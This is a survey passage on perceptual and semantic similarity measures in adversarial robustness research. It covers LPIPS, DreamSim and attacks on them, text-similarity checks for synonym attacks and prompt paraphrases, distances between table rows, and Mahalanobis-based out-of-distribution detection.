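*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites earlier work in which better classifiers sometimes gave worse similarity measures, and it questions whether a measure needs deep features at all. Its own index builds embeddings by linear prediction.

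Agreement with human judgments on BAPPS also leaves out much of what matters for safety. LPIPS averages differences over image positions, so painting out a distant pedestrian affects only a small part of the average. The BAPPS participants compared the overall look of images and were not asked whether an object had disappeared.

### DreamSim

DreamSim (2023) is designed to capture larger differences, such as changes in a scene's layout, an object's pose or what the picture shows. It concatenates image embeddings from CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained to match images with captions, and DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two images' concatenated embeddings.

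*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) reports that DreamSim's developers tuned its networks on NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images labeled with human similarity judgments. DreamSim agrees with people 96.16% of the time on NIGHTS. This figure isn't comparable to the 69.8% for LPIPS on BAPPS, because the two collections contain different images and different amounts of human disagreement.

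### Can LPIPS predict what people notice?

Forced-choice tests rank distortions that people can already see, but setting a perturbation budget requires a distance below which people notice nothing. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested whether LPIPS could provide such a distance, using adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs.

The study used seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two attacks stayed within L2 and L∞ limits, one altered the image's JPEG encoding, one bent the image slightly, one shifted its colours, and two used LPIPS as the limit. Participants saw one image of a pair for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, participants called them different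 only 4.1% of the time.

The team called the share of "different" answers the perceptibility of an attack. It had a correlation of 0.94 with the mean LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2 distance. When attacks of different types were about equally perceptible, their LPIPS distances were also similar, while their Lp distances varied widely.

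This is good evidence that LPIPS can measure different kinds of attack on one scale, and no Lp norm did this. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages, one pair for each attack at each strength. Averaging removes the variation between images, and a budget has to work for each image. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledged that the true threshold may depend on the image.

### LPIPS as a perturbation budget

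Laidlaw and colleagues measured the perturbation budget with LPIPS instead of a norm, and set ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Checking whether an image is within this budget is easy, but searching the permitted set is much harder than searching a norm ball because the set has an irregular shape.

Two attacks search for images that fool a classifier while staying within a limit on perceptual distance from the original. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent adapts the usual small-step attack on norm balls, but it can only approximately move the image back within the limit. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack raises the classifier's error while applying a penalty whenever the image exceeds the limit, and adjusts the penalty until the image fits. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that resisted them best, the first attack left 26.6% accuracy and the second left 9.8%. Both attacks faced the same model and limit, so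 the gap of almost 17 points is entirely due to how well each one searched.

Testing with this budget revealed failures that the usual tests had missed. A classifier trained against L∞ perturbations had 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but 0.0% under the Lagrangian attack. Nearly all images vulnerable to L2 or bending attacks were also vulnerable to the Lagrangian attack.

An evaluator also has to choose which network computes LPIPS. If each classifier under test computes its own distances, the set of permitted images differs between classifiers, which makes their scores hard to compare. Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet as the separate network that set the budget in an evaluation, because its distances matched human judgements best.

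Their version of LPIPS also differs from the original by leaving out the fitted weights and taking the square root of the final sum, so distances in the two versions aren't directly comparable. Without the square root, the distance can violate the triangle inequality. For example, feature lists at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbors and 4 between the two ends, and 4 is more than 1 + 1.

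### Attacks on the measures themselves

Learned similarity measures are neural networks, so small, deliberate changes to an image can fool them. When such a measure is used to define which perturbations are small, it has the same weakness as the model being tested.

Ghildyal and Liu took the 12,227 unanimous BAPPS triplets and perturbed the copy that a measure had scored as more similar to the reference. An attack succeeded if the measure then scored the other copy as more similar. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual small-step attack, could change each value by at most about 3.8/255. A second attack could change only one pixel and used only the measure's scores. The table counts only triplets where the measure's original choice matched people's.

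| Measure | Choices reversed by PGD | Choices reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |

Changing a single pixel overturned four out of five correct LPIPS choices. DISTS matched human judgments nearly as often as LPIPS did and resisted PGD better than L2 did, so a metric that matches human judgments isn't always less robust. But DISTS still failed on two-thirds of the triplets under the one-pixel attack.

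An attacker can fool a similarity measure without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu slightly distorted the shapes in 2,726 images to fool LPIPS, applied 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and tested other measures on the results. The altered images reversed 26% of SSIM's correct choices and 33% of DISTS's. The researchers judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and did not test this with participants.

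Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked LPIPS directly by searching for an L∞ change of at most 0.05 that moved the LPIPS features as far as possible. Nearly all of the ImageNet photographs they tried ended up more than 0.5 from the original in LPIPS distance. They took 0.5 from Laidlaw's study as the level above which people can see a difference. However, they print the squared LPIPS formula, for which that threshold would be a different number. Their limit of 0.05 is also larger than 8/255, and they called the changes nearly imperceptible without testing this on people.

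DreamSim proved just as fragile. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked the reference image in NIGHTS triplets but not the two variants. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.16% to 46.27% under an L2 change of 0.5, and to 0.93% under a change of 2. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 change of 2 would move each colour value by little more than one step on the 256-level scale. In a separate test on 500 ImageNet photographs, an L2 change of 1 raised the mean DreamSim distance from 0 to 0.6, a distance that DreamSim also gives to plainly different pictures.

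The direct attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim make the distance too large for a change that people hardly see. This is a serious weakness for copy detection, because a pirate could get a copied picture past the filter. In a robustness test, some nearly invisible perturbations fall outside the budget, so a model can pass the test and still be vulnerable to them. The opposite error, a small distance for a picture that should get a different label, would make a model look worse than it is, but these attacks don't show how common that error is.

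### Robust measures and the agreement they give up

Ghazanfari and colleagues developed R-LPIPS in response to the attack on LPIPS. They refitted the weights, perturbing one of the two copies at every training step. On distortions made by neural networks, the original LPIPS agreed with people 83.52% of the time without an attack and 68.37% when an attacker could change one copy by up to 8/255 in L∞. For R-LPIPS, the figures were 83.04% and 74.80%. Agreement without an attack fell more on traditional distortions, from 74.58% for LPIPS to 70.94% for R-LPIPS.

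The choice between the two measures can change how robust a classifier appears. When the Lagrangian attack's budget was measured with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, the accuracy of Laidlaw's best CIFAR-10 classifier under that attack fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. Both budgets were 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives smaller distances to the same perturbations, so its budget probably allows larger ones, which may explain part of the drop.

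LipSim's robustness is proven rather than inferred from resistance to known attacks. A change to an image can't move its embedding by more than the L2 size of that change, so perturbing one of two images can't change the measured distance between them by more than the size of the perturbation. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to imitate DreamSim and then tuned it on NIGHTS.

One version of LipSim agreed with people 85.58% of the time, almost 11 points less than DreamSim, but it still scored 72.20% under the L2 change of 2 that reduced DreamSim to 0.93%. LipSim's proofs cover much smaller changes. Another version, with 82.89% agreement, had a certified score of 66.39% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), meaning that on this share of triplets it chose correctly and no perturbation within that radius could reverse the choice. At 108/255 (about 0.42), the certified score was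 23.46%. Certified scores are lower limits on LipSim's true robustness and the much higher scores under attack are upper limits, so the true value could lie anywhere in a wide range.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) takes a newer approach, measuring similarity with the embeddings of CLIP models already trained to resist attacks. The table compares one of these models, R-CLIP, with R-LPIPS and an ordinary CLIP model tuned on NIGHTS. All figures are percentages of agreement with people.

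| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, L∞ attack | NIGHTS, L2 attack | BAPPS | BAPPS, L∞ attack | BAPPS, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, tuned | 95.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| R-CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |

Even without tuning on human choices, R-CLIP loses only about five points on NIGHTS and none on BAPPS. Under attack, it keeps most of its agreement with human choices on NIGHTS, but on BAPPS its agreement falls far below the 50% expected from guessing. R-LPIPS also does much worse in these tests than in its developers' own, so resistance to one team's attack was a poor guide to resistance to another's.

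### How papers in 2026 use the scores

Recent papers on attacks mostly use older measures, reporting SSIM or LPIPS to argue that their changes to images are slight. They differ in how much they conclude from the scores.

*Unlearnable Faces* (2026), which perturbs photographs of faces to protect privacy, calls its changes less perceptible than a rival method's because their LPIPS distance is 0.161 compared with 0.240. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) interpret such distances more carefully in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They limited how much an L1 attack could change any single value, forcing it to spread its changes. On ImageNet, a limit of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance of one attack by about 68% and its DISTS distance by about 62%, while the attack kept 95% of its success rate. They presented this as lower measured distortion and explicitly declined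 to call it imperceptibility, which their evidence could not establish without human participants.

An LPIPS distance alone means little to most readers, so it helps to compare it with the distances for familiar image changes. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares its attack with JPEG compression, blur and noise. JPEG compression produced lower LPIPS distances despite leaving significant artefacts, so a low distance doesn't guarantee that a picture looks undamaged.

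Two measures can also disagree about the same images. At equal strength, the two versions of the attack on the detectors both scored about 0.96 on SSIM, but their LPIPS distances were about 0.24 and 0.38. Depending on which measure a paper reported, the attack could look mild or obvious.

A score is even weaker evidence when the method has used it as a constraint. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) uses protected images with a pixel budget of 2/255 and an LPIPS constraint, and reports an LPIPS distance of 0.010. The constraint partly explains the low distance, so the distance isn't an independent check. The paper's SSIM of 0.990 is better evidence because SSIM wasn't part of the constraint. Overlap with a metric's training data can cause a related problem. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* reports no LPIPS result for one dataset because its images came from the collection used to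 train the LPIPS network.

### Medical, infrared and radar images

People usually label ordinary photographs correctly, so human perception is a natural standard for judging whether two images are similar. This standard is less reliable for medical images. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that small perturbations may alter features that matter for a diagnosis without leaving visible traces. A change that looks harmless to an untrained person, or even to a radiologist, may therefore affect the diagnosis.

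Curl and colleagues ran seven attacks on tissue, skin, retina and chest images in 3,500 configurations. For vision transformer models, the correlation between SSIM and the attack's success rate was only 0.05. This is weak evidence about whether SSIM suits medical images, because attacks with full access to these models succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, leaving almost no variation to explain. The models had also been trained only on everyday photographs. The correlation of −0.96 between SSIM and L2 is more informative, because it suggests that SSIM added little to L2 in these experiments.

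A hospital could repeat the forced-choice test with radiologists, asking which of two altered scans would lead to the same diagnosis as the original. This would be a better standard than overall visual similarity if the diagnosis is visible in the scan. When the diagnosis depends on a biopsy, the biopsy result should also determine which changes to the scan count as harmless.

Infrared and radar data have no natural appearance. An infrared camera records radiation, and software turns the readings into shades of grey or false colours, so choosing another palette can change SSIM or LPIPS without any change in the readings. LPIPS can use features from AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, and there is little reason to expect those features to capture the differences that matter in a radar return. An engineer can instead determine how much noise, interference or calibration drift the sensor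 produces, and whether a change of that size could hide an object or create a false one.

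## Similarity between texts, prompts and table rows

Changing a pixel by one level out of 256 can go unnoticed, but the smallest possible change to a text is a different letter, which any reader can see and which can change the meaning completely or not at all. For example, changing one letter in a mechanic's note that reads "the brakes are now safe" gives "the brakes are not safe", which reverses the meaning. The paraphrase "You can rely on the brakes again" changes most of the letters but keeps the meaning. A model that reads such notes should change its answer for the one-letter edit but not for the paraphrase, so a useful similarity measure has to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the one-letter edit is.

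### Candidate measures for text

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The original note is 1 edit from the version with the opposite meaning, 2 from a version with the harmless typo "braeks", and more than a dozen from the paraphrase. A limit on edit distance is useful when an attacker is willing to misspell words, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, but it is of little use otherwise.

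Counting replaced words does no better, because replacing "now" with "not" and replacing "safe" with "fine" each count as one word. A third measure divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words they contain between them. The reversed sentence scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the paraphrase scores only 2/10, or 0.2, although the paraphrase should score higher because it is closer in meaning to the original.

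Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings can identify a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic and leaves out negation. The two brake sentences have the same topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

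BERTScore uses a language model to give each word an embedding that depends on the rest of the sentence. It then matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. In the brake example, four of the five words have an exact counterpart, so "not" has only a small effect on the average. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which similar learned metrics underestimated how much a negation changes the meaning.

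Entailment models predict whether one text follows from another. Two texts count as equivalent if each follows from the other, which should rule out both contradictions and lost details. For instance, "the front brakes are safe" follows from "the brakes are safe", but not the reverse. If the model's predictions are right, this two-way check suits a robustness test better than a similarity score does.

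People can judge directly whether two texts mean the same thing, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share many words. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. Researchers increasingly ask a language model such questions instead, because it is cheaper.

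### What people made of synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues used human judges to check two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. One film review praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error because the new words changed the review's meaning.

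Judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that the team proposed as a minimum. These averages don't give the share of texts that kept their meaning.

The team then used people's ratings to set stricter limits. A replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, up from 0.5 in TextFooler, and the whole text needed at least 0.98. A grammar checker also had to accept the result. With these limits, average ratings rose to about 4, and the share of successful attacks on the language model BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, success rates rose back to 53–87%.

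Most of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from a loose definition of similarity. The results under the strict limits don't prove that BERT is robust, though, because those limits also exclude paraphrases that reword a whole sentence. Morris and colleagues did not establish how BERT would perform on those.

The looser limits had also made TextFooler look more effective than GeneticAttack. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones.

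In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label texts from nine word-replacement attacks as positive or negative. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of disagreement.

The share of texts that kept their label ranged from 55.4% for two of the attacks, little better than chance, to 87.5% for the best. TextFooler's texts kept their label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than unaltered texts, even though Morris's judges had been unsure whether the same attack preserved meaning. Both findings can be true because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably favourable. Keeping the label is enough for testing a sentiment classifier, but it would not be enough for testing a system that extracts drug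 doses from the same kind of text.

### Embeddings and model judges in recent tests

Software that runs AI agents often uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited one such check, which flagged a rewrite when its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning, because even the lowest-scoring one had a similarity of 0.832. A change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

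Raising the threshold would not have fixed the check, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful changes. People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but nearly every word to restate it. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. A measure that responds mainly to wording will therefore tend to rate reversals as more similar to the original than restatements are.

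Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the original. On these, the two best of nine embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The set-up used in the audited check was close to chance. Embeddings therefore carry some information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it.

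An entailment model, an obvious replacement for the deployed check, separated faithful from harmful rewrites 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on a separately written set of 40 pairs (confidence interval 36% to 71%). The audit is small, with one author and one person labelling the pairs. Its finding about the deployed check is secure, because a result of 0 out of 56 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its comparisons between models are much less so.

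*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with sentences in more than 275 languages. Each embedding model was given a sentence in another language, its English translation and an altered English version. The model passed if it rated the correct translation as more similar to the original sentence. No model passed every time. Models detected negation most easily and did worse when the alteration swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or with a more general one ("bird" for "penguin"). Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs with one altered sentence than on single sentences.

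Embeddings are also sensitive to rewording that preserves meaning. *PTEB* (2025) paraphrased the texts in 20 datasets for testing embedding models, and the models' average scores fell on 18 of them.

Language models used as judges give lower similarity scores when a sentence is negated, but the size of the drop varies between models. Aksoy and colleagues asked seven models to rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100. The documents differed in only one sentence, where the researchers had inserted "not", swapped a name, or exchanged "and" and "or". All seven models scored negation lowest and the conjunction swap highest. For a single sentence and its negation, average scores ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

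In documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more to 99% of the pairs with a negated sentence, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A threshold of 90 would therefore accept nearly all of these reversals with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and reject most of them with GPT-4o. Scores also varied with the instructions. Gemma's average for negated documents was 81 with the team's scoring guide, 91 when the guide no longer described what each band of scores meant, and 64 with a standard guide that puts more weight on equivalence. Since the team always negated a sentence by inserting "not", the judges may have reacted to the word itself, and a change from "withhold" to "administer" could be harder for them to detect.

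### Prompt-sensitivity scores

A prompt-sensitivity score measures how much a language model's performance depends on the wording of its instructions. An evaluator chooses n prompts that should be equivalent, runs the model on the same test questions with each, and records the accuracies A₁ to Aₙ. The usual summaries are the spread (the standard deviation or the gap max Aᵢ − min Aᵢ) and the worst case, min Aᵢ.

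*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an early study that found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts differing only in details such as spacing and capital letters. In another early study, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%.

These summaries can also miss instability. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model gets only the first right with one prompt and only the second right with another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is zero, even though both answers change with the prompt. Some scores therefore measure variation on each question. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes one of these, PromptSensiScore, which measures how much a model's responses to the same input vary between prompts.

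*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The team used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They always took each model's most likely output, so random sampling did not cause any differences between answers.

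Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right with the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. Individual answers were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results.

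The largest of these figures need some care because results on the factual questions could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counted as a change. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but the model was right on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of those two percentages, could have switched between right and not right.

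Faghih and colleagues also define strict accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every listed wording. It is the counterpart of robust accuracy, with a list of paraphrases in place of the norm ball. Because no list contains every equivalent wording, strict accuracy can overestimate but not underestimate the share of questions the model would answer correctly in all of them, provided that the listed paraphrases really are equivalent.

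### Who decides that prompts are equivalent

In that study, GPT-4.1-mini also checked whether its own paraphrases asked for the same information. An entailment model then had to give a score of at least 0.75 for each version following from the other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

That agreement is high, but errors accumulate in a worst-case score. If each paraphrase independently had a 4% chance of changing the question, about 18% of sets of five would contain at least one that did. A model could then be marked wrong for correctly answering a different question. The team reports that stricter checks with several judges left its conclusions unchanged, so paraphrase errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though they could still affect the exact figures.

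*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how the wording of instructions affects model judges, also explicitly assumes that paired prompts are equivalent. If they are not, a model that answers both correctly counts as unstable. The benchmark checks mechanically that paired prompts ask for the same set of answers and don't invert the question. However, no independent reviewers had judged the prompt pairs, and the developers rejected their own model-based check as circular.

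Different judges can also give different impressions of how similar the same prompts are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three language models gave a set of paraphrased prompts average similarity scores of 79%, 81% and 84%, and sentence embeddings gave 0.93. People asked whether the prompts required the same task gave 76 out of 100. The scales aren't comparable, so these scores don't show which judge was strictest. But 0.93 is well above a customary threshold of 0.80, so an evaluator who used only that threshold would have had no reason to check the prompts further.

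Small details can decide whether a paraphrase counts as equivalent. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one answer option for the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" was "wind direction and amount of erosion". The annotators rejected the paraphrase "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows" because the answer had to consist of terms, though a more lenient judge would have kept it. A judge can also too readily accept a paraphrase that barely changes the text, so *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates harmless text changes, reports edit distance alongside a model's verdict on meaning.

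The method used to mark answers can greatly affect how sensitive a model appears to be to prompt wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 when a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, and 0.005 when another language model marked the answers. The paper concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking.

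This is convincing for average accuracy. But when people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions, only 86% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Among the other 14%, gains on some questions must have largely cancelled losses on others when the template changed. The result is therefore consistent with what Faghih and colleagues found, even though the two papers' findings on how sensitive models are seem to conflict.

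### Distances between table rows

Banks, hospitals and network operators mostly use tables, in which each row describes a case and each column has its own unit. If two loan applications are compared by the L2 distance between their raw numbers, a difference of 100 euros in income outweighs a difference of 20 years in age. If the bank records income in thousands of euros, the same difference in income is only 0.1 and hardly counts. Analysts usually rescale the columns to avoid this, but the choice of scale then determines how many euros of income count as much as one year of age.

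A change from one category to another has no natural size. A common encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the one that applies and 0 elsewhere. Switching categories, for example from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0], then always has an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that numerical changes can fool a model at a much smaller L2 distance. An L2 limit below √2 rules out any change of occupation, while a limit just above it lets a nurse become a doctor or a miner, both at the same distance. Numbering the categories instead creates a false order, as *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) notes, because category 2 then lies between categories 1 and 3.

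One alternative it mentions is Gower's distance, which handles both numeric and categorical columns. It divides the difference between two numbers by the column's range, and counts 0 for matching categories and 1 for different ones. The distance is the average over all columns. Suppose the table has columns for age, income and occupation, with ages spanning 60 years and incomes spanning 100,000 euros. Changing an applicant's age by 6 years and income by 5,000 euros gives (0.1 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.05. Changing only the occupation gives (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33, as much as moving the age across its entire range. The distance no longer depends on the units, but the weight given to a change of category is still arbitrary.

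Relations between columns cause a different problem. The amount, interest rate and term of a standard loan determine the monthly repayment, so changing only the repayment by one euro produces a row the bank's software could never have created. This row is very close to the original by any of these distances, but a model's error on it may not matter in practice. Mahalanobis distance allows for columns that tend to vary together, but it doesn't enforce exact rules like this one. An evaluator has to write down the rules and reject rows that break them.

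Correcting invalid table rows can noticeably change a robustness score. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks designed mostly for images failed to produce valid rows, and that their success rate fell once the rows were corrected. Silva's testing tool also gives less weight to successful attacks whose rows are far from the original.

Researchers have proposed measures that fit tables better. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists some that weight columns by their importance to the model, and others that consider what it would cost an attacker to change each value and what the attacker would gain. Both this paper and *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for tabular models, still use L2, on the grounds that nobody had compared the proposed measures with each other or with human judgement.

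People have no instinct for how similar two rows of numbers are, so for tables, as for radar data, it is better to base the similarity measure on the source of the error. An applicant who wants to mislead a bank can round up an income more easily than invent a degree, so it makes sense to measure distance by how hard each change is to make. If the errors come from a clerk's typing, incomes of 30,000 and 80,000 count as similar because they are one keystroke apart.

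## How far an input lies from the training data

Tests on daytime photographs are poor evidence of how a model will handle photographs taken at night. An engineer has to compare a new input with a whole dataset to know whether test results apply to it. An input is in-distribution if it follows the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so an OOD detector calculates a score for each input and rejects inputs whose scores are beyond a threshold.

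### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature varies in the training data, which Euclidean (L2) distance ignores. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features, both averaging 0 over the training data, with variances of 1 and 100. The point (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the centre, and (0, 10) has a distance of 10. Their Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 1, because (3, 0) is three standard deviations from the centre along the first feature and (0, 10) is one standard deviation away along the second.

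Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5 respectively. The second point is farther because training inputs rarely have one feature high and the other low.

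Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe how the usual detector applies this to a trained classifier:

1. Run the training inputs through the classifier and record each one's embedding φ(x) just before the final layer.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from every embedding the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
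4. For a new input, compute (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value.

The formula gives the squared distance, so the two points in the first example would score 9 and 1. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses this kind of score to look for abnormal tissue in microscope images.

The method assumes that each class's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that some strong classifiers violate both assumptions. In one of them, embedding lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, and short embeddings got small distances whether or not the image resembled the training data. A plain black image activates few neurons, so its embedding tends to be short and the detector could accept it as an ordinary photograph.

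To address this, Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its own length before step 2. On one classifier, the original detector failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, where failing means accepting at least 10% of the images in a test. With the division, it failed none. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the same distances but also measures how much they vary across the classes, since a familiar input should be close to one class mean and far from the others.

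### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new embedding to the closest training embedding, or to the k-th closest so that one stray training image does not determine the result. It does not assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. If a class consists of day and night photographs that form two separate clusters, the class mean may lie in the empty space between them. An input whose embedding falls exactly on that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0 but a large nearest-neighbour distance.

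However, the detector has to store and search the training embeddings, and it still needs a suitable distance. Delseny and colleagues list this as the drawback of all neighbourhood methods. Many detectors use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding but, unlike Mahalanobis distance, doesn't rescale the features by their variances.

### How researchers score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two standard metrics for detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure near 0% means the detector ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

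The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. By convention, in-distribution inputs are the positives. A lower FPR95 is better.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. Suppose detector A ranks 10% of in-distribution inputs as more unusual than every OOD input, and detector B ranks 10% of OOD inputs as more familiar than every in-distribution input. If both rank the remaining inputs correctly, both have an AUROC of 90%. But A can accept 95% of in-distribution inputs only by accepting every OOD input too, so its FPR95 is 100%, while B's is 10%.

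Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 classifiers trained for ImageNet, using five outside datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for one of these classifiers, a base-sized ConvNeXtV2. The method in the first row uses only the classifier's highest class probability, and ViM combines the embedding with the class scores.

| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImages-O | NINCO | Textures | SSB-hard | Mean |
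|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 8.7 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 36.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.5 | 16.5 | 40.9 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 31.2 |
| ViM | 1.1 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 47.7 | 22.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.4 | 9.4 | 30.3 | 30.4 | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 1.3 | 7.8 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 46.9 | 21.0 |

The choice of outside dataset matters more here than the choice of detector. Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepts 1.3% of the images in iNaturalist, which show plants from outside ImageNet's categories, but 46.9% of those in SSB-hard, whose categories resemble ImageNet's. Leaving out SSB-hard would lower the detector's mean false acceptance rate from 21.0% to 14.5%.

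Most of the outside datasets in OpenOOD also mistakenly include some pictures of ImageNet categories, so a detector that correctly accepts such a picture gets a worse score. NINCO excludes these pictures, and the lowest FPR95 of any classifier on it was 18.4%.

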